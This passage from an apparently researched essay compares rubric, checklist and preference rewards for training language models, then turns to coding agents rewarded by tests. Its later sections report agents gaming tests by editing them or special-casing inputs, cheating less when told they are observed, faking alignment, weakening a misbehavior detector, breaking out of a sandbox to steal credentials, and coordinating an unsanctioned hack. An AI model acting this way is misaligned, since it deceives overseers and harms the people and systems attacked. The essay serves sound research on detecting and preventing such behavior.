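The content of the rubrics helps explain this. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2 percent of the total weight. Items that require a response to avoid something, such as false statements or invented details, made up 8.6 percent. During training, the share of items the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

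The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead. Physicians' rubrics have it too, though less severely. On HealthBench, 76.1 percent of the weight rewards the presence of something and 22.5 percent rewards its absence. Grading with and without the rubric also disagreed less on HealthBench. Excluding ties, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on about 68 percent of prompts, and graders without it preferred the original on about 57 percent. This doesn't show that physicians' rubrics make safer rewards, because the model was trained on the model-written rubrics in both cases. The HealthBench answers were also shorter, so they had less padding to penalize.

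### Whether graders without a rubric are a fair standard

The evidence of deficiency depends on judge models that have no rubric, and these models have their own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite research showing that judge models tend to favor long, flattering and self-praising answers. A bias toward length would have helped the trained model, so it can't explain why the judge models preferred the original.

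The graders' instructions might explain part of it. They had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. An answer with five or more false claims got the lowest mark for correctness, however many true claims it also contained. When the trained model met more of the rubric items that reward including something, its answers tended to contain more claims, both true and false, but the share that were false hardly changed. Whether such answers are less accurate depends on what the reader needs. A patient who might act on any sentence should care about the number of errors, while a doctor scanning for possibilities might accept a few more for better coverage.

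In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several trained models with the original model, first using the same prompt as Mahmoud and colleagues and then a different one. Changing the prompt raised one model's win rate from 20.7 to 88.6 percent. They did not report results for the ordinary rubric reward under the second prompt, so it is unclear how far that reward's poor result depends on the wording.

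Physicians did not compare the two sets of answers in the Scale AI study either. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts only on whether a response met a given rubric item. This supports using the panel to judge individual items, but it is little evidence that the panel's overall preferences are reliable. Training clearly made the answers much longer, and the rubrics barely penalized the added length. It is less certain that the answers became worse overall, although all three graders judged them worse and nearly tripling the length is hard to defend for most questions.

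### Repairs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses judge error by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric items at each training step. A trick that fools the judge on one item therefore no longer raises the reward at every step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable.

The experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check. Late in training, the largest model's average score from Claude on difficult HealthBench questions was 30.1 with about half the rubric items dropped, compared with 28.2 without dropping any. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark, it was 57.4 compared with 50.4. With items dropped, GPT-4o-mini also credited fewer items that Claude rejected.

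Dropping items slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, all the runs with the largest model peaked near step 200 and then fell, by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a better model than dropout did by the end. To find that peak, though, developers would need the expensive judge or a signal like the probability gap. The experiment also could not test whether dropout helps with deficiency, because both judges used the same rubrics.

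Ryu and colleagues address deficiency by scoring precision as well as coverage. Coverage is the usual rubric score. For precision, a judge model splits the response into sentences and calculates the share that are both necessary and factually correct. A sentence is necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the rubric, and sentences that serve the same item divide the credit. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores, which with equal weights is:

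reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If 10 of an answer's 20 sentences count toward precision and its coverage is 0.40, the reward is 0.44. If the model adds ten sentences and only one is useful, coverage might rise to 0.45, but precision falls to 11/30. The reward then drops to 0.40, while the ordinary reward would have gone up.

The table shows the results on medical questions.

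| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two added items required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They probably failed because they were a small part of a long rubric and because a single yes-or-no verdict can't reward a model for removing one bad sentence out of fifty. The researchers also tested other methods that reward only coverage, and the best of these was preferred to the original 10.6 percent of the time.

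The 68.0 percent figure comes from the grading prompt that favors short, accurate answers. The figure was 84.8 percent with the second prompt, so the improvement doesn't depend on the first prompt's wording. However, the method defines "necessary" by the rubric, so a correct and important warning counts as padding if the rubric's author forgot to include it. The method therefore adds the missing penalties for padding and errors, but it can make the rubric's omissions more harmful.

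In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. One language-model agent writes a response that meets every item but has a serious defect. If a second agent confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the original rubric checks only that the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the third agent revises the rubric.

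In tests on pairs of responses where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics ranked 77.1 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method addresses deficiencies in rubrics, including vague items that let wrong answers pass. But the same language model wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, so defects it doesn't recognize will stay in the rubric, which is a serious limit in medicine.

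### When experts disagree

A judge can be wrong only if there is a correct verdict, and physicians often disagree about what it is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether responses met particular rubric items. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases, most of which had only two graders. They judged items met 77 percent of the time, so two physicians answering independently at that rate would have split on about 35 percent of cases. Their agreement was therefore only moderately better than chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, and no judge model can do much better against verdicts like these.

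Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they split on 13.4 percent. Supplying the missing details could therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

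Psychiatrists agreed even less in Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study of mental health advice from AI. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute practice session with the shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about the risk of encouraging suicidal thoughts than about the risk of punishing behavior related to attention deficit disorder.

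These correlations make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. If most responses are of similar quality, even raters who differ only slightly will have a low correlation, just as range restriction lowers the measured validity of a hiring test. A typical rating was about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average on a five-point scale.

That does not explain the ratings for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of responses a 2, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the stricter one said a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which represents neither view.

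A narrower item would help with part of this. Both psychiatrists could easily agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) compares rater agreement across studies and reports much higher agreement on some more tightly defined tasks, such as checking whether the instructions in a web benchmark are ambiguous. But the psychiatrists would still disagree about whether the reminder belongs in the rubric and how much weight it should get. Someone has to decide that before training, and writing the decision into a rubric at least lets other clinicians see and challenge it.

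## Checklists and reward models compared on the same task

The experiments described so far used different base models, prompts and training methods, so they do little to help a developer choose between a written rubric and a preference reward model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same prompts with the same method, and changed only the source of the reward.

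### Checklists drawn from failures

The researchers made checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They first had four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer each prompt, to get responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used these responses to list the ways they could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. Asking a language model to turn each prompt directly into yes-or-no questions would have been simpler, but the resulting checklist can repeat the prompt.

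The 72-billion-parameter model also graded each response, scoring it from 0 to 100 on every item. The researchers averaged 25 scores per item. If code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they included the result of a short program in the average. The response's total was the weighted average of its item scores.

One prompt was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the large model gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. When it used a checklist covering whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

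For training, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from the untrained model and let the reward source decide which was better. They kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most and used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from the pairs without consulting the reward again. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, it minimizes:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

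Here p is a response's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the untrained model, β is a constant, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Lowering the loss makes A more probable relative to B than it was at the start. The formula doesn't include the scores, so two reward sources that rank a pair the same way produce the same training example.

### Results on five benchmarks

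The researchers compared checklists with two ready-made reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. Three of their five benchmarks test whether responses satisfy stated constraints. IFEval uses programs to check mostly format, while InFoBench and FollowBench include more open-ended requirements. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, measure how often a judge model prefers the response over one from a version of GPT-4.

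| Source of reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

Only training with checklists improved all five scores. The last row is the best evidence that the written items mattered, because training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the model's scores on IFEval and InFoBench. The programs explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, since a model trained with checklists but no programs still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

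Skywork did better than the checklists on general requests. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 11.3 points, while the checklists raised it by 2.7. After an adjustment for length, Skywork still led by 41.5 to 37.1. ArmoRM also beat the checklists on AlpacaEval, and Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since the checklists have a clear advantage only in following explicit instructions.

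Some of the differences are small. The checklists beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench. The IFEval average combines strict scoring with loose scoring, which tidies up each response before checking it. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts with every constraint met went from 72.5 to 72.6 percent with checklists and fell to 68.0 percent with Skywork. Under loose scoring, it rose from 75.0 percent to 77.3 percent with checklists and 75.8 percent with Skywork. Skywork's loss under strict scoring may therefore come mostly from minor additions that break a strict format. The published average for Skywork also seems slightly low, because its four components average 76.4. The researchers warn that IFEval scores varied between training runs, so slight differences are probably noise.

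How the team wrote the checklists also mattered. Lists written straight from the prompts did equally well on InFoBench, at 84.3, but left the IFEval average below its starting point. The paper gives that average as 76.9, although its four components average 75.8. Either figure suggests that an explicit list may do no better than a reward model if its author hasn't looked at how answers fail.

### Tests that resemble the reward

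InFoBench breaks each instruction into requirements and counts how many a response meets, which is very close to what the checklists rewarded. The result is still useful for requests such as three short paragraphs in Spanish, where the prompt states most of what a good answer needs. But it gives little information about qualities that the prompt leaves out.

Whether training appears to help can depend on the checklist. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's case-specific items but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on items that represent a consensus among physicians, for the same queries. The same judge model applied both lists. The consensus items cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

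The reward models predicted preferences better than the checklists did. RewardBench consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and a scorer has to pick it.

| Scorer | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| ArmoRM | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Checklists | 80.7% | 71.4% | 88.5% |

The checklists were at some disadvantage in this test because the model that wrote them saw no sample answers. Viswanathan and colleagues take the results as further evidence that accuracy on such pairs poorly predicts how well a reward trains a model. But both reward models also beat the checklists on AlpacaEval, which measures general preference, so the results fit the simpler explanation that training on each kind of reward improves what that reward measures.

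The comparison also favored the checklists in other ways. The 72-billion-parameter model wrote its checklists for these exact prompts, whereas the reward models had 27 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on other data. Grading with checklists took about four days on eight high-end processors. It would have been fairer to compare them with a reward model trained on people's choices on the WildChat prompts, using a similar amount of compute.

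### Little pressure, and one early repair

The rewards scored only responses from the untrained model. If the model learned a new trick during training, the resulting responses were never scored, so it could not refine the trick by trial and error. The experiment therefore put little optimization pressure on either kind of target. It can't show which would hold up better in long reinforcement learning, where quality has fallen under both preference reward models and rubrics.

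Reward hacking still occurred in early experiments, where the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added one general item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It required the response to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context. They made no comparable change to the reward models.

This fix might not work under stronger optimization. When Ryu and colleagues added two similar items to medical rubrics and trained a model with reinforcement learning, the judge still preferred the untrained model's answers on nearly every prompt.

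### Rubrics compared with a judge's overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues used reinforcement learning in medicine and science to compare rubrics with a judge model that rated each response from 1 to 10. The judge was given only the response in one version and also a reference answer in another. The baselines did not include a preference reward model. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations for models trained with each reward.

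| | Overall rating | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the rubric column, the model that wrote the rubric was given the reference answer. A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and the two together helped more. The gap between 35.9 and 23.9 percent therefore overstates what the rubric format contributed. When both conditions included a reference answer, the rubric's advantage was 4.2 points.

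HealthBench favors rubric training, just as InFoBench favors checklists. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is more independent. On that test, the best rubric method scored up to 7 percent higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's rating without a reference answer. On HealthBench, the gain was up to 31 percent, in an experiment with different training prompts.

The benefit also depended on the judge. Rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 percent with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9 to 25.0 percent with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family. A fixed list of four general items, covering correctness, completeness, concision and practical help, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. These results support using prompt-specific rubrics over a weak judge's rating without a rubric, but they don't show whether rubrics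 are better than a model of human preferences.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In an older experiment at OpenAI, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) compared written rules with human feedback. They wanted a model that refuses harmful requests but not safe ones, and they began with a written policy on which requests to refuse and how.

For the human-feedback version, annotators who knew the policy rated responses from 1 to 7, and the team trained a reward model on those ratings together with its usual data on helpfulness. For the other version, the team split the policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the reward became:

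total reward = helpfulness reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability)

The sum also included a few probabilities that the response belonged to a particular class, such as ideal refusals. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked artificial responses in the order the policy required. They needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which they used to improve the instructions for the model that judged the statements.

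Researchers from the team then evaluated the finished models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Safe requests not refused | Responses without disallowed content | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 95.8 |
| With human safety feedback | 84.7% | 100.0% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it weights unnecessary refusals and harmful answers equally. A company that considers harmful answers much worse could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model, which gave none in this test. The sample was also small, with 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal.

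The first human-feedback model had been far worse, refusing every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had rated four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the sets for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added refusals to the data by hand and used the retrained model for the comparison. A judge applying the rules would have penalized unnecessary refusals from the first one the model produced.

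Both versions started from the same written policy, so the experiment compared two ways of applying it. The policy lost some of its content when annotators turned it into examples and a reward model learned from them. The rules supplemented a preference reward model, and unnecessary refusals rose slightly when the researchers removed that model's score on safety-related prompts. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, where they suggested using human preferences to judge overall quality.

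### No long comparison under equal conditions

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a long comparison, under equal conditions, between training against rubrics and training against a reward model fitted to human choices. Ryu and colleagues came closest. Using the same base model as Viswanathan's team, they trained on medical prompts for about 290 steps of reinforcement learning and compared two rewards from the same grader model. The first was the usual rubric score. The second was 1 if the grader preferred the new response to the untrained model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

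| Training reward | Rubric coverage | Preferred to the untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Grader's preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |

Each reward did better on the measure it resembled. A different model, GPT-5.4, made the final judgments, but it compared outputs with the untrained model's, as the preference reward had.

This experiment suggests that a judge comparing whole responses can penalize padding that a sum of rubric items rewards. It doesn't test an outcome-learned target, because it used no human choices. The researchers told the grader to base its preference on rubric coverage, necessity and factual correctness, so both rewards applied written standards.

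Most rubric methods add the items up before training, so the model still learns from one number. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ordinary rubric rewards in *Open Rubric System*. It also weakens a theoretical argument for rubrics that some researchers consider decisive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that a single reward score is bound to leave out some dimensions of quality, while rubrics keep the dimensions separate. Separate items do help developers find errors by showing why a response scored well.

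Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, report stable gains from replacing a reward model with their own rubric system in reinforcement learning. Their judge writes rubric items for each pair of responses under a general guideline, which they refined against about 2,000 pairs labeled by people. Their system mixes written standards with learned preferences, as do several others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and reward both for predicting recorded preferences. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds rubric items during training by comparing pairs of responses, and reports improvements of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone. If a mixed system like these performs better, it is hard to tell whether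 the written standards or the learned preferences are responsible.

### The lack of a neutral yardstick

Longer training would not by itself make a comparison fair, because someone still has to decide which finished model is better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point out that rubrics and pairwise preferences each define quality, so neither can be the standard for judging the other. They tried to get around this by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three levels of quality, from intermediate to excellent. Fifty-one lawyers then assessed the results on 30 tasks. Each lawyer scored documents with expert-written rubrics on some tasks and chose between pairs on others.

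Choices recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did. Averaged over tasks, the rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, where the better document came out ahead 66.9 percent of the time with choices and 54.2 percent with rubrics. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for rubrics.

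Much of this advantage may come from length, because the documents meant to be better were usually longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which they had reversed which document was longer, and estimated that about 66 percent of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to all the judgments, the rest of the advantage is about 6 percentage points, not far above the rubrics' 4. The lawyers were not necessarily mistaken, because longer legal work can cover more exceptions and so may be better. But even this standard depends on what the researchers meant by quality when they instructed Claude.

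A fairer training experiment would use the same budget for human choices as for rubrics, on the same prompts. Training would continue after each model stops improving, since stopping early could hide a later decline. The final test would also have to differ from both rewards used in training.

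## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

It is easier to check whether a program gives the right output than to judge which of two legal documents is better. Developers therefore often use a simpler kind of reward to train *coding agents*, language models that edit files and run commands. After the agent changes some code, a computer runs a set of tests on the result. A typical test gives the program a fixed input and compares its output with the expected one. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This doesn't require an annotator to choose between answers or a judge model that might misread a rubric item. But a test suite can be completely explicit without being based on any theory of what the program should do.

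### A sorting function with three tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the reward comes from three tests:

- [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]
- [5, 4] should become [4, 5]
- an empty list should stay empty

The agent could write a program that stores these three answers and returns any other list unchanged. The program would earn the full reward without being able to sort. A fourth test of the same kind would not help much, because the agent could store a fourth answer.

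The developer would do better to write down what sorting means. No number in the output can be smaller than the one before it, and the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The table shows what four programs do with the list [9, 2, 4, 2].

| Program | Output | In order? | Same numbers? | Passes the three tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the three answers | [9, 2, 4, 2] | No | Yes | Yes |
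| Always returns an empty list | [ ] | Yes | No | No |
| Sorts but drops repeats | [2, 4, 9] | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sorts correctly | [2, 2, 4, 9] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four programs pass the original tests, but only one meets both requirements. The program that drops repeats could easily be an honest mistake, and it passes the original tests because none of them contains a repeated number.

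A computer can check both requirements without being given the right answer, so it can generate as many new tests as the developer wants. Ten different numbers in random order have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of already being sorted, so a single random list will almost certainly expose the program with stored answers.

The original tests are exact but deficient because they sample the construct instead of defining it. Tests derived from the definition still cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If no random list had more than 1,000 numbers, a program that fails only on longer lists would pass. Only a proof covering all inputs would rule out such failures.

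Few programs are defined as completely as sorting, and even the definition of sorting leaves out speed and readability. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes an agent working on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

Tests can be contaminated too. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, OpenAI said it dropped SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, partly because the tests might reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require an error message whose exact wording the task never specified.

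### Boats, blocks and walking robots

Researchers saw agents exploit exact targets long before language models wrote code. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The game counted these points correctly, but they were a poor measure of racing. The agent repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

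By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

They also explained how to repair the Lego reward, which had measured only the height of the red block's bottom face. A fuller definition of stacking would require the red block to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. As with sorting, these requirements follow from what the task means, but a designer can easily forget one. They added that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. A target that worked for one model can therefore fail when developers train a better one on it.

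### How often agents cheat

In June 2025 METR reported that recent models were cheating on its evaluations. It found and catalogued cases using automated checks of the models' written reasoning. It concluded from this reasoning that the models knew users would not want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

In one METR task, an agent had to make a training script run faster while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. METR found cheating in almost 100 percent of attempts, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. The article used this task because it was the easiest to cheat on, so the figure doesn't represent METR's tasks in general. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models on similar scenarios. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

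In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted cheating without having to judge what a model intended. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might expect 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was faulty. An agent could then pass only by violating the instructions.

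On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time when one test had a wrong expected answer, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9 percent of the time. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as writing code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

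These rates apply to tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on unaltered software tasks from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent.

Some newer models cheat less. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports a test that also used impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them without an instruction not to cheat and 20.0 percent with one. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0 and 37.5 percent, respectively.

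*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark. Fable 5.2's lower rate may partly reflect its response to being tested. In one environment with an obvious way to cheat, it cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but this fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

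### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat on coding tests affects a model's other behavior. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through further training on documents describing them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those methods worked.

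The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehavior. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary chat but not in programming.

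Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the cheats only from roughly 70,000 artificial documents, and two of the four began to cheat.

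The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. The researchers averaged each model's misbehavior rate over six evaluations. In the four runs where models had learned about cheating from documents and then cheated, the averages ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. In the run with the highest average, the model misbehaved 65 percent of the time in a scenario about framing a colleague, which accounted for all but 2 of the 12.8 points.

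Cheating may not explain all of this either. Two of the models behaved worse after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. Of the two models that learned to cheat from documents, the larger misbehaved significantly more than its counterpart trained without the cheats. The evidence was weaker for the smaller model, whose counterpart had also drifted toward misbehavior.

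A later Anthropic experiment found severe but narrower effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The original model never made an unauthorized attack.

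The trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or where misbehaving could not earn reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its behavior fits what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, which means pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. Such a model is hard to detect because it can do well on ordinary alignment tests.

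The attacks were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately chosen vulnerable environments. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a real attack, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents of this kind. If they are right, a deficient test can do more harm than letting a bad program through. The same may be true of a deficient rubric or preference reward model, since a model that games either one also learns to prioritize the score over the task.

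### What exactness makes possible

Exact tests also make failures easier to study. If a faulty program passes a test, a developer can usually reproduce the result, find the gap in the test and count how many other programs exploit it. Judge models are less reliable for finding such failures. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to identify cheating from records of the agents' work. The models detected 86 to 89 percent of cases on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger software tasks. In one case, the judge accepted an agent's explanation that code violating the instructions was for "backward compatibility", although the contradictory tests had already shown that the program cheated.

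Because tests are exact, training should also be able to run much longer before quality falls. A preference reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's responses move away from the reward model's training data, which is why the counseling and fiction runs got worse within 200 steps. A test makes the same comparison however unusual the program is, so quality need not fall until the agent finds a gap in the tests that earns reward more easily than honest work does. That can happen early if the agent already knows about a gap, as the models in the UK replication did.

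### Does patching ever end?

A critic can object that developers who fix one gap will always face another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives this objection some support. It reports that some training environments for computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating then spread to environments that were not part of its training. Anthropic audited every training environment in that group and removed the faulty ones from future runs.

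Still, Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, so this kind of work seems to help. But Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models get smarter. After investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misbehavior could be.

Some safeguards block many ways of cheating at once. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

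The result for hidden tests needs caution because a rate near zero was almost guaranteed: an agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. The experiment also involved no training. In reinforcement learning, each reward gives the agent a little information about the hidden tests, so it could gradually learn to handle only the kinds of input they contain. Hiding the three sorting tests would stop an agent from copying their answers, but a program that dropped repeated numbers would still pass.

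Clearer instructions had large effects in some settings and small ones in others. The loose instructions asked agents to follow the task description and not change the tests. The strict ones also told them to stop and explain if a test was faulty. A separate change let agents end a task by asking for human help. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
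|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Larger software tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Larger software tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for human help | Larger software tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for human help | Larger software tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

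The option to ask for help did much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so developers can't assume that a fix for one model will work for another.

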